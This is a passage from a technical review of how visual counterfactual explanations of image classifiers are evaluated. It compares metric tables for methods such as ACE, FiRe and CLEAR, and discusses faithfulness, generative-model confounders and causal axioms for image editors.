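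Sometimes no edit is both valid and realistic. If the mouths in real portraits never rose above x₁ = 0.8, the line of real portraits would end before the boundary. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case. They tried to add beards to portraits of women, a rare combination in CelebA. L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that edits a compressed image, flipped 74.8% of the portraits by pasting facial hair onto the faces. Their own method, C-VCE, flipped only 1.3%. They count the low rate as a strength because C-VCE keeps to the correlations in the dataset. But some women have beards, and an engineer who wants to know how the classifier treats them learns almost nothing from C-VCE.

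### How the weights choose an edit

The weights on the classification loss and the distance loss determine where an edit ends up. In the example, the classification loss is (2 − s)², which is smallest at a score of s = 2, well past the boundary. The distance loss is λ times the squared distance from the input. The table compares a search over all images with a search along the line of real portraits.

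| λ | All images: edit, score | Real portraits only: edit, score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.19, 0.57), 1.90 | (1.33, 0), 1.33 |
| 1 | (0.18, 0.55), 1.82 | (1, 0), 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.17, 0.50), 1.67 | (0.67, 0), 0.67 |

In the first search, λ changes the length of the edit but not its direction, so a stronger distance penalty never makes the edit realistic. At λ = 2, this search flips the label but the realistic search does not. Adding a realism constraint without changing the other settings may therefore lower the flip rate, and restoring it requires a smaller λ and larger edits.

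No single λ suits every input either. Along the line of real portraits, a portrait that starts at x₁ = 0 flips only if λ is at most 1, while one that starts at x₁ = 0.6 still flips at λ = 2.5. A setting that works for the first portrait changes the second more than necessary. FiRe, the method of Zeng and colleagues, deals with this by weakening the push towards the target class as the probability of that class rises, and stopping once it reaches 85%.

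### Conflicts that a better editor removes

Suppose a program also changes a third feature, the hair, by 0.5, although the classifier ignores hair. The realistic flip is then at (1, 0, 0.5), a distance of 1.12 from the input. Leaving the hair alone reduces the distance to 1 without reducing validity or realism. Conflicts in published scores can come from a real trade-off between criteria or from unnecessary changes like this one, and experiments that switch parts of a method on and off help to tell them apart.

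Jeanneret and colleagues scored ACE at four stages. The first is the intermediate image. The second and third are produced by passing that image through the diffusion model again; the second uses the shortened denoising process from the attack, and the third uses every denoising step. The fourth is the finished edit, for which ACE thresholds the difference between the intermediate image and the input to obtain a mask, then redraws only the area inside it. Each table cell gives the value for "smile", then "age", on CelebA.

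| Stage | FID | sFID | MNAC | CD | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate image | 1.87; 3.93 | 4.63; 6.71 | 3.48; 3.76 | 3.05; 3.17 | 99.82; 99.55 |
| Shortened pass | 8.31; 7.10 | 10.30; 9.09 | 3.43; 3.13 | 1.68; 2.66 | 99.97; 99.77 |
| Full pass | 2.64; 4.23 | 4.61; 6.20 | 3.16; 3.53 | 1.56; 3.04 | 93.37; 93.50 |
| Finished edit | 1.27; 2.08 | 3.97; 4.62 | 2.94; 2.94 | 1.73; 2.82 | 99.86; 99.35 |

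The full pass removes artefacts, but more than 6% of the portraits no longer flip. Jeanneret and colleagues expected this loss, because the attack had optimised the image for the shortened process. The finished edit recovers the lost flips and also improves FID, sFID and MNAC, so most of the apparent conflict between realism and validity came from the procedure. For "smile", the finished edit is better than the intermediate image on all five scores. The shortened pass still has a slightly better CD and flip rate on both tasks, but a much worse FID. The finished scores correspond to the ℓ1 variant of ACE for "smile" and the ℓ2 variant for "age", so the two tasks should not be compared with each other.

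A similar experiment in *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concerns the conflict within each step of the search. A generative model supplies a direction v towards a natural image, and the classifier's gradient supplies a direction u towards the target class. The two conflict when u has a component opposite to v. CLEAR reduces this component in proportion to the conflict and keeps the rest of u. For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (−1, 3), the cosine similarity is −0.32, and CLEAR's settings reduce the opposing component by 63%, which changes u to (−0.37, 3). The table gives the results for "smile" on CelebA-HQ.

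| Opposing component | FID | MNAC | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 4.47 | 2.16 | 0.71 | 99.7% |
| Removed | 3.66 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 95.6% |
| Reduced in proportion | 2.18 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 99.6% |

Proportional reduction scores better than complete removal on all four metrics, so part of that conflict was also avoidable. Compared with keeping the component, proportional reduction gives a much better FID and MNAC but a lower COUT.

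Diversity also conflicts with minimality, at least as researchers measure it. Jeanneret and colleagues generated several edits of each portrait and averaged the LPIPS distance between them. DiME scored 0.213, while ACE without its final restoration step scored 0.110. Varying ACE's denoising steps raised its score to 0.144. They attribute part of DiME's lead to changes in regions that should stay the same, such as the background. A method can therefore raise its diversity score by adding a different irrelevant change to every edit.

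### How closely the scores agree

If several scores measured nearly the same thing, a researcher could drop some of them. Chowdhury and colleagues write that ℓ1 distance, LPIPS and FID have strong positive correlations in their comparison, and that validity correlates negatively with all three. They describe this in words, but their results allow a check. These are the rank correlations across the seven rows for each dataset:

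| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and LPIPS | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 and FID | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| LPIPS and FID | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Only Fashion-MNIST supports the claim for all three pairs. With seven rows, a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be due to chance, and two of the rows come from the same method. CEM alone accounts for much of the disagreement. On MNIST it has the best LPIPS and the second-best FID, but the second-worst ℓ1 distance.

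The negative correlation with validity comes mainly from CEM and REVISE, which reached the target class on only 3% and 2% of the digits but had the two best FIDs. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that adversarial edits explain these good scores. Edits that barely change the image and never flip the prediction would also score well. On Fashion-MNIST, Mirror-CFE's early edits have 99% validity and the best ℓ1 distance, LPIPS and FID of all seven rows, so high validity does not require a poor distance score. However, some of these early edits are adversarial, like (0.1, 0.3) in the example.

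### Scores with an optimum

Tables usually mark each score with an arrow to show whether higher or lower is better. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) omits the arrow for FID, LPIPS and SSIM, all computed between the inputs and the edits. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. No difference means that the program made no edit, and a very large difference means that it destroyed the image, so the best value lies in between.

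In the two-feature example, the best distance is 1. A shorter edit fails to flip the label or relies on the pattern, and a longer one changes more than necessary. For a real photograph, the best distance is unknown and varies between images. When two methods are equally valid and realistic, the smaller change is still preferable, so the objection to the arrows applies mainly when a reader looks at one of these scores alone.

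COUT depends on how far an edit goes past the boundary, and this can conflict with FID even at a constant flip rate. Zeng and colleagues built FiRe up in stages and tested each on CelebA-HQ "smile":

| Version of FiRe | FID | MNAC | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits at one noise level | 19.13 | 2.95 | 0.88 | 95.2% |
| With FiRe's masks | 3.97 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 99.9% |
| With adaptive guidance | 3.47 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 99.9% |
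| With early stopping | 1.98 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 99.9% |

Each addition improves FID and MNAC but lowers COUT. Zeng and colleagues explain that FiRe keeps the first sufficient edit instead of raising the target probability further. This limits COUT. If the target probability jumped to 0.85 with the first batch of pixels and stayed there, COUT would be about 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. A method that continues to a probability of 0.99 can score up to 0.98 without being any sparser. For a fair comparison of COUT, all methods would stop at the same target probability.

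### Curves instead of single points

Every method has a setting for the strength of its edits, and a table usually reports only one value of it. A sweep runs the method at several strengths and plots two scores against each other. Oueslati and colleagues did this for C-VCE and L-DVCE on CelebA, with flip rate on one axis and ℓ1 distance or sFID on the other. At the settings they chose for their main comparison, the results for "smile" were:

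| | Flip rate | ℓ1 per value | Identity preserved | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-DVCE | 99.8% | 0.0227 | 95.1% | 11.65 |
| C-VCE | 97.9% | 0.0156 | 94.5% | 11.42 |

These two rows don't show whether C-VCE makes smaller edits because it is the better method or because it stops earlier. According to Oueslati and colleagues, the curves show that stopping earlier doesn't explain the difference, since C-VCE has the lower ℓ1 distance at any given flip rate. The sweep also shows how much the last few flips can reduce realism. When the researchers increased L-DVCE's strength until the flip rate reached 100%, its sFID rose above 24, and the faces developed white patches.

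Ntrougkas and colleagues plotted COUT against FID for counterfactual explanations of deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that distinguish manipulated faces from genuine ones. They edited 400 manipulated images from each dataset until the detector labelled them "real". For each method, they reported the setting with the highest COUT among those with an FID between 10 and 30, a range in which they found the edits visible and the person still recognisable. The table gives flip rate, FID and COUT for one of the detectors. DISC fits a separate network to each input. Stable Diffusion is an image generator, which they fine-tuned for this detector.

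| | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|
| DISC | 100%; 14.3; 0.19 | 100%; 12.5; 0.46 |
| ACE | 55%; 28.0; −0.10 | 50%; 21.0; −0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion | 98%; 18.7; 0.44 | 95%; 27.5; 0.30 |
| Counter-DECEIVR | 100%; 18.7; 0.82 | 100%; 20.4; 0.61 |

On FaceForensics++, Stable Diffusion and Counter-DECEIVR have nearly the same FID and flip rate, so the gap in COUT is good evidence for Counter-DECEIVR. On Celeb-DF, Counter-DECEIVR has a higher COUT than DISC but also a higher FID, and the two methods' full curves are close at low FID. FIDs ranging from 10 to 30 are too far apart to treat as equal. ACE's results are harder to interpret because about half of its edits failed.

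Curves can also reveal settings that worsen some metrics without improving any others. FiRe adds a fixed amount of noise to each portrait before editing. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the noise level from 0.4 to 0.2, the flip rate fell from 99.9% to 87.3%, and FID rose from 1.98 to 5.37. Face similarity and MNAC also got worse, even though less noise preserves more of the input.

If a sweep takes too much compute, researchers can compare the methods at equal flip rates, as with DiVE100, but they should not adjust the distance settings after seeing the results. Strong edits, which lie far along a curve, need a separate check because they may show what the generator tends to draw. At high strengths, Counter-DECEIVR removed a person's glasses in one example, which Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute to the generative model rather than the detector.

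### Scores in the 2026 papers

*FiRe* and *CLEAR* still use the scores from the ACE experiments, namely FID, sFID, FVA, FS, MNAC, CD, COUT and flip rate. Neither reports agreement with a second classifier on the face tasks. The next table gives their figures for CelebA-HQ, with "smile" before "age" in each cell. MaskDiME and RCSB are recent methods that restrict the edit to part of the image. MaskDiME does this with a mask that changes during the search.

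| CelebA-HQ | FID | sFID | FS | MNAC | CD | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1; 18.7 | 27.7; 27.8 | 0.67; 0.66 | 2.63; 2.10 | 1.82; 4.29 | 0.65; 0.56 | 97.0; 97.0 |
| ACE ℓ1 | 3.21; 5.31 | 20.2; 21.7 | 0.89; 0.81 | 1.56; 1.53 | 2.61; 5.40 | 0.55; 0.40 | 95.0; 95.0 |
| RCSB | 3.04; 4.92 | 20.0; 27.3 | 0.93; 0.96 | 1.22; 1.47 | 3.22; 5.16 | 0.83; 0.80 | 98.9; 99.4 |
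| MaskDiME | 2.51; 4.43 | 18.1; 19.4 | 0.94; 0.88 | 1.41; 1.82 | 2.67; 4.67 | 0.69; 0.63 | 99.4; 99.6 |
| FiRe | 1.98; 3.02 | 17.9; 18.6 | 0.93; 0.90 | 1.22; 1.46 | 2.58; 4.72 | 0.62; 0.55 | 99.9; 99.9 |
| CLEAR | 2.18; 4.11 | 17.4; 19.0 | 0.94; 0.91 | 1.30; 1.38 | 2.28; 4.94 | 0.65; 0.67 | 99.6; 100 |

For CelebA, the figures come from *FiRe*:

| CelebA | FID | sFID | FS | MNAC | CD | COUT | Flip rate (%) |
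|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE ℓ1 | 1.27; 1.45 | 3.97; 4.12 | 0.87; 0.78 | 2.94; 3.20 | 1.73; 2.94 | 0.78; 0.72 | 97.6; 96.2 |
| RCSB | 2.98; 2.94 | 4.79; 4.94 | 0.91; 0.88 | 2.24; 2.14 | 2.78; 3.63 | 0.87; 0.81 | 99.8; 99.3 |
| MaskDiME | 0.71; 0.77 | 3.29; 3.33 | 0.91; 0.83 | 2.78; 2.22 | 2.41; 3.21 | 0.87; 0.79 | 100; 100 |
| FiRe | 0.69; 0.73 | 3.14; 3.29 | 0.93; 0.85 | 1.71; 1.81 | 2.59; 3.43 | 0.57; 0.54 | 100; 100 |

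The same six researchers wrote *FiRe* and *CLEAR*, but *CLEAR* leaves FiRe out of its comparison. It therefore marks CLEAR's FID as the best on both CelebA-HQ tasks, although FiRe's is lower on both. FVA is at least 99.9% for RCSB, MaskDiME, FiRe and CLEAR on all the tasks reported, so it no longer distinguishes the leading methods. CD has not improved along with the other scores. On CelebA "smile", MNAC falls from 2.94 for ACE ℓ1 to 1.71 for FiRe, while CD rises from 1.73 to 2.59, which is consistent with the conflict between these two scores.

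No method is best on every score. A weaker test is whether one method *dominates* another, meaning it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto front. On CelebA-HQ, FiRe and CLEAR both dominate ACE ℓ1 on both tasks. Neither dominates DiME on "smile", because DiME has a lower CD despite its FID of 18.1.

With eight scores, domination is rare. Of the nine methods with complete results for CelebA "smile" in *FiRe*, only DiME is dominated, by ACE ℓ1. One version of FastDiME is worse than another on seven scores and is not dominated only because its COUT is 0.01 higher. The test counts a difference of any size as a real advantage, even if it comes from sampling error. Each additional score also gives weak methods another chance to avoid being dominated, so researchers should choose the scores before they see the results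 and treat tiny differences as ties.

### Numbers copied between papers

Many rows in these comparisons repeat numbers from earlier papers, which saves computation but can combine results from different experiments. For ACE ℓ2 on CelebA "age", *FiRe* lists a flip rate of 77.5% and an FID of 2.08. The ACE paper reports the same FID but a flip rate of 99.35%. If the lower rate comes from a rerun, the FID was measured on a different set of edits. On CelebA-HQ, *FiRe* and *CLEAR* list a flip rate of exactly 95.0% for both variants of ACE on both tasks. These figures are probably the lower bound that Jeanneret and colleagues stated, not measured rates.

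Changing the explained classifier or the test settings can even reverse a ranking. For zebra and sorrel, Luu and colleagues reported an FID of 63.1 for ECED with a ResNet50 and 124.9 for DVCE with a Swin transformer, which put ECED clearly ahead. In the CLEAR comparison, Zeng and colleagues repeat the 63.1 for ECED but give DVCE 33.1, which puts ECED clearly behind. The change of classifier may account for part of the difference.

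Scores with the same name can have different definitions. Oueslati and colleagues describe their sFID as a sliding-window FID that compares local parts of the images, which differs from both ACE's split FID and the spatial FID used for image generators. *CLEAR* follows the ACE protocol but cites a paper on image generation for sFID. This may be a citation error, but anyone reproducing the score has to find out which formula *CLEAR* used.

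Papers also report the same metric on different scales. Oueslati and colleagues divide ℓ1 distance by the number of values and report 0.0156, while others report sums in the thousands. Converting between them requires the image size and the range of pixel values. Chowdhury and colleagues report LPIPS values of at most 0.33 on the digit and clothing images but up to 31.68 on the blood cell images, which suggests that one part of the table is scaled by a factor of 100.

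For edits that explain ConvNeXt, Väth and colleagues report average distances of 1.2 million for ℓ1 and 620 for ℓ2. For an image with n values, the ℓ1 distance cannot exceed √n times the ℓ2 distance. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so an ℓ2 distance of 620 allows an ℓ1 distance of at most 275,000. The published figures would fit if the team had treated each group of 50 images as one long list of values. Their comparisons between classifiers remain usable, but their distances are not comparable with those from other papers.

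### A minimal set of scores

After testing a longer list, Väth and colleagues recommend reporting at least four scores:

- **Target accuracy**, because an edit that does not reach the target class is not a counterfactual.
- **Oracle target accuracy**, measured with several oracles, to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples.
- **LPIPS** for closeness, because it matches human perception better than pixel distance does.
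- **FID** for realism, as the only realism score on their list.

They drop original accuracy because a reasonably well-tuned method should at least move the image out of its original class, so the score is more useful during development. They also drop pixel distances, which some counterfactual and adversarial methods minimise directly.

Their results show why fewer scores would not be enough. All the edits for RandomNet failed, but they have nearly the same FID as those for AlexNet (1.18 and 1.16) and a better LPIPS, so without target accuracy they would look about as good. ConvNeXt scores better than Madry on target accuracy, LPIPS and FID, and Madry does better only on the oracle scores.

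Ntrougkas and colleagues reject oracles and evaluate each edit only with the detector it explains. They argue that different detectors rely on different evidence, so "transfer is neither expected nor desired". This objection is strong when the purpose is to expose one classifier's peculiarities, but evaluating without an oracle leaves adversarial edits undetected. Using a distilled copy of the classifier as the oracle is a possible compromise.

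The minimal set also lacks measures of sparsity and diversity. To measure sparsity on faces, a researcher would have to add MNAC or a similar count. Väth and colleagues consider diversity important but left it out of their experiments because generating several edits per image would have taken too long. They propose measuring it with LPIPS between the edits, but this would reward irrelevant changes, as DiME's score suggests.

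None of the four scores measures whether people find an explanation useful. Väth and colleagues regard expert judgement as crucial in applications, but also as subjective and impractical for large datasets. LPIPS comes closest to a human rating, but it reflects only how similar two images look to people. A person can find an edit very similar to the input and still not understand why the label changed.

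## Why the concept behind a decision has no ground truth

An edit explains a decision only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it changes what the explained classifier f relies on. A classifier relies on a feature of an image if its output changes when that feature changes and everything else stays the same. For a feature a of image x, the size of the effect is

effect of a = p(y′ | x with a changed) − p(y′ | x)

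Suppose raising only the corners of the serious man's mouth changes the probability of "smiling" from 0.10 to 0.90, while raising only his cheekbones leaves it at 0.10. The effects are 0.80 and 0, so f relies on the mouth. An edit that raises both is only partly faithful, because it suggests that f also relies on the cheekbones.

Researchers can check a class label against human annotations, but nobody has annotated the concept behind a decision. In a sense the information exists, since the mechanism leading from image to output is in principle known, as Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. But researchers lack a translation of its millions of multiplications into words like "mouth" and "cheekbones". Bender and colleagues note that ground-truth explanations are rarely available. The main exceptions are experiments in which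 researchers plant the feature themselves.

### Faithfulness, validity and the correct label

A counterfactual can be valid without being faithful to the classifier. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three methods to change a handwritten nine into an image that the same classifier would label a seven. The method that only penalises distance returned an image almost indistinguishable from the nine. A method that relies on the classifier's confidence returned what looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches through a generative model, returned a plausible seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven, so validity cannot show which describes the classifier best. Plausibility cannot show this either, because REVISE's result also depends on a generative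 model outside the classifier.

Faithfulness also differs from correctness of the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, studied a smile classifier trained on portraits whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled. They call an edit a "true" counterfactual if it makes the person smile by changing the mouth, and a "false" one if it only makes the watermark bolder. These terms describe the person in the picture, so the "false" counterfactual is the faithful one if the classifier relies on the watermark alone.

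Faithfulness does not replace the other criteria, because invisible noise that flips f also changes something f responds to.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

Imagine two smile classifiers. Classifier M uses only the mouth and classifier C only the cheekbones. Suppose also that in every real portrait the cheekbones are raised exactly when the mouth is. M and C then give the same output for every photograph. They differ only on edited images:

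| Edit to the serious man's portrait | Classifier M | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the mouth | Smiling | Not smiling |
| Raises the cheekbones | Not smiling | Smiling |
| Raises both | Smiling | Smiling |

If an editing program always raises both the mouth and the cheekbones, its edits have the same FID, FVA, MNAC and oracle agreement for M as for C, because none of these scores depends on the explained classifier. (Using a distilled copy of f as the oracle would be an exception only if the copy responded differently to the two edits together.) Flip rate does depend on the classifier, but only on its final answer, so it is 100% for both M and C. Yet an engineer should conclude from the edits that M uses the mouth and C uses the cheekbones. Flip rate can show that an edit lacks the feature the classifier uses, as the mouth edit does for C, but not that an edit includes an unnecessary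 one.

COUT also runs f on partly edited images, so its value can differ between M and C. Suppose the edited pixels are inserted in four batches, starting with those that changed most. The mouth enters in the first batch and the cheekbones in the second, and the probability of "smiling" jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the decisive feature enters. COUT is then 0.6 for M and 0.2 for C. If the cheekbone pixels had changed most, the values would be reversed, so a COUT of 0.2 alone does not identify the decisive feature.

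Altmeyer and colleagues propose a score that makes more use of the classifier. Starting from random images, they repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the raw score for the target class, adding a little noise at each step. The resulting images are typical of the class according to the classifier, and the edit's average distance from them measures its unfaithfulness. This can reveal when a plausible seven owes its appearance to the generative model, but it does not separate M from C. If 1 stands for a raised feature and 0 for an unraised one, M's typical smiling faces are (1, 0) and (1, 1), since cheekbones do not affect its output, and C's are (0, 1) and (1, 1). The edit that raises both features is at (1, 1), so its average distance is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for both classifiers.

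### What real images leave undecided

The assumption that M and C agree on all real faces has a formal counterpart in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020). The paper proves that if the data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, then for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all the data but almost arbitrarily different gradient-based explanations. Training fixes the classifier's behaviour along this surface but not in other directions.

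They illustrate this with a bank that scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third input, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score without changing any decision, because this term is always 0. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so an explanation based on the weights makes gender look negligible.

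As a remedy, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the explanation that lies along the data surface. For the bank, this restores the weight of 0.9 for gender, which varies independently of income, but it cannot separate income from taxes. For M and C, the gradients with respect to mouth and cheekbones are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and projecting either onto the direction in which real faces vary gives (0.5, 0.5). The theorem concerns saliency maps, but an image-editing program that stays strictly on the surface has the same limitation.

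In practice, the agreement is never perfect. Some people have high cheekbones and a closed mouth, and an engineer who collects enough photographs of them can tell M from C without editing any images. Such exceptions also help during training. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars when 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network learned to ignore colour, but TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, still gave colour the maximum importance of 1.0. Correlation Difference, whose formula does not contain f, can make the same error.

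The argument about scores doesn't require the two classifiers to agree perfectly, because the scores are still the same on every set of portraits for which both classifiers change their decisions. But it assumes that both receive the same edits. Most editing programs follow f's gradients, which point to the mouth for M and to the cheekbones for C, so a program that can change the two features separately should produce different edits for M and C. How often the edits are ambiguous therefore depends mainly on the generative model.

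### The generative model as a confounder

A generative model learns which features occur together, and it may add a feature that f ignores. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe one way this happens in programs that steer a diffusion model with a list of attributes c. A single weight ω strengthens the whole list:

p^ω(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^ω

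Suppose the list is "smiling, young", and two candidate images are equally likely and match "smiling" equally well. One matches "young" with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.4. If the two attributes are independent given the image, the program favours the younger face by 2 to 1 at ω = 1 and by 8 to 1 at ω = 3. A researcher who raises ω to get a clearer smile also gets a younger face. Xia and colleagues give each group of attributes its own weight, but this requires knowing in advance which attributes should stay the same.

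It is often unclear whether an added feature comes from the generative model or from f. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* reports that ACE put dark patches on some women's chins when it changed them from "young" to "old". The paper treats the patches as meaningless artefacts and attributes them to the correlation between beards and age among men. But ACE follows f's gradients, so f may have learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, in which case the patches would be the most informative part of the edit. Copying only the patch onto the original portrait and running f again would help show whether f responds to it.

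The opposite problem is that the generative model may be unable to reproduce the feature f uses. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) tested this by training a classifier on images that a generative model had reconstructed without editing. The results indicated that the local details lost in reconstruction contained key information for classification. If f recognises an animal by a fine texture that the model blurs, the search has to flip f's decision another way, perhaps by changing the background, and the engineer will see only that change.

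Some combinations of features may also be impossible to generate. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) suggests this may be true of an image editor that failed to produce the intended mix of weather conditions. The same editor sometimes moved or recoloured vehicles when it was supposed to change only the weather.

An engineer can run f on unedited reconstructions to detect some of these problems. A large change in f's output means the reconstruction has altered something f uses. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because the model that makes the reconstructions may reproduce a feature accurately and still be unable to change it without changing others.

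### Several edits can each be enough

Even a perfect generative model would not always yield a single right answer. Bender and colleagues show a classifier that changes its decision from "blond" to "not blond" if the hair becomes darker or if the person gets a beard. Both edits are faithful, so neither is the only correct explanation. To find more than one, their method SCE blocks the directions used by earlier edits of the same image. They typically looked for only one or two edits per image, because few distinct ones exist.

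Researchers can also prevent the search from making the most obvious change. *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* (2019) explained an age classifier using an editor that has a control for "young". The search would otherwise have used that control, so the researchers fixed it and let the search change twelve other attributes. This reveals other ways to make f classify a face as older, but not which of them mattered for the original photograph.

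Any ground truth would have to be a set of edits, and a score that compared an edit with only one of them would penalise the others. An engineer looking for shortcuts wants the whole set, but a person affected by the decision may need only one edit that they can act on.

### Does the smallest edit isolate the cause?

One objection to the two-classifier argument is that the smallest edit that flips f should contain only the cause, because any superfluous change increases the distance. This is true for M and C if the editor can change the mouth and cheekbones separately. If it can only raise them together, the smallest edit is the same for both classifiers.

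The distance measure also has to rank the changes properly. Suppose a third classifier adds the heights of the mouth and the cheekbones and outputs "smiling" when the total reaches 1, so it relies on both equally. If a full change to the mouth has an ℓ1 pixel distance of 300 and a full change to the cheekbones has a distance of 200, the smallest edit raises only the cheekbones. If a face verification network measures the distance instead, the smallest edit might raise only the mouth, because the network probably gives more weight to bone structure. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the choice of feature comes from the distance measure.

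The smallest edit establishes only the limited claim stated in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022): if x′ is the closest image to x with a different label, every image closer to x than x′ has the same label as x. One could test this by sampling images within that distance and running f on them. For photographs, hardly any other test image will be that close, so the sample would have to consist of other edits of x. Even if the claim is true, it gives only the distance to the nearest change of label and does not identify a feature.

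### Undoing one change at a time

A better reply is to test influence directly by taking an edit that flips f's prediction, undoing each of its changes separately and seeing how the prediction changes. The table adds two classifiers to M and C, one that requires both features and one that accepts either.

| Classifier | Both raised | Mouth undone | Cheekbones undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, mouth only | Smiling | Not smiling | Smiling |
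| C, cheekbones only | Smiling | Smiling | Not smiling |
| Requires both | Smiling | Not smiling | Not smiling |
| Accepts either | Smiling | Smiling | Smiling |

The test distinguishes all four, but the last row is easy to misread as showing that neither feature matters, because the prediction never changes. A classifier that reacts to something else in the edit, such as the lighting, would give the same row. Undoing both features at once tells the two classifiers apart. In general, the changes have to be tested in combination, and ten changes have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

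*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) automates a similar test. It moves each coordinate of a generative model up and down by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, measures the change in the classifier's prediction, and keeps the coordinates with the largest effects. To summarise a class, it counts the images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15. It discards coordinates that push the prediction in opposite directions. This removes unreliable coordinates but might also remove a real feature whose effect depends on the rest of the image.

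Goyal and colleagues define the average result of such a test as the *causal concept effect* (CaCE):

CaCE(a, f) = E[f(image) | a present] − E[f(image) | a absent]

Here a researcher sets the concept a and keeps all other concepts fixed. The accuracy of the result depends on the process that creates the images. Suppose a generative model also raises the cheekbones in 80% of the images in which it should raise only the mouth. For classifier C, the estimated effect of the mouth is then 0.8, although the true effect is 0. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own generative model, which might add cars when asked for bicycles. They also note that the definition fails for mutually exclusive concepts, since one cannot change without the other.

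Researchers can measure how well an editor separates features. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) edited one attribute at a time in 1,000 images and used CLIP to measure the changes in all the others. The intended attribute changed most, though CLIP may confuse attributes that often occur together.

The test also needs a list of candidate concepts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* takes its candidates from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in CLIP's feature space. A concept missing from the dictionary cannot appear in the results under its own name. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, a direction named "tracks" produced 40 verified flips, but the edited images showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. A flip can also be verified even if other components change.

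### Counterfactuals about the classifier and about the world

A counterfactual can be about the world (what would this man look like if he were older?) or about the classifier f (what would have to change for f to classify him as old?). Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, distinguish the two by the order of their steps. A counterfactual about the world starts with an intervention, such as raising the man's age, and follows its effects through a causal model. His hair turns grey and his skin wrinkles, whether or not f uses either feature. A counterfactual about the classifier starts with the desired output and looks for features that produce it. Parafita and Vitrià warn that this search may add changes that merely make the true cause more likely, and that a reader could mistake these changes for causes.

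The two questions can be combined. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) uses a causal model of attributes to generate counterfactual images and tests a classifier on them for bias. This can show that f treats the man differently when he is older, but not which features f used if several change with his age.

Counterfactuals about the world have no ground truth either, because nobody can photograph the same man both as he is and as he would otherwise have been. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, therefore test an image editor against three axioms that hold in every causal model. Let h(x, a, a*) be the editor's output when it changes the attributes of image x from a to a*.

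- **Composition:** setting the attributes to the values they already have changes nothing, so h(x, a, a) = x.
- **Effectiveness:** the edited image has the requested attributes, so an oracle that reads attributes from h(x, a, a*) returns a*.
- **Reversibility:** changing the attributes and then changing them back restores the original, so h(h(x, a, a*), a*, a) = x.

Monteiro and colleagues measure composition and reversibility as the distance between the original and the result, often after several repetitions. If ten edits that should change nothing blur the man's hair, composition is poor. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter test that compares changing several attributes in sequence with changing them all at once. Reversibility applies only if the real process is invertible, which is usually hard to establish. *Counterfactual Generative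 Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that always returns its input scores perfectly on composition and reversibility, so only effectiveness can reveal the failure.

An editor can satisfy all three axioms without producing faithful explanations, because none of them involves the classifier being explained. Suppose an editor raises the cheekbones whenever it adds a smile and lowers them when it removes the smile. The man's face may move in exactly this way, and the edit would flip both M and C. An edit that raised only his mouth would explain M better but would be a worse prediction of how he looks when he smiles.

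The axioms can still help with the direct test. Monteiro and colleagues measure effectiveness for each attribute separately while the editor holds the others fixed, the kind of edit an engineer needs to tell M from C. But they have to replace the ideal oracle with trained networks, which they caution may use shortcuts. Like the attribute oracle behind MNAC, such a network might predict "high cheekbones" from the mouth. Monteiro and colleagues reduce this risk by resampling the training data until the attributes are independent, which is possible only if every combination of attributes occurs in the data.

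## Tests with planted features and real-world checks

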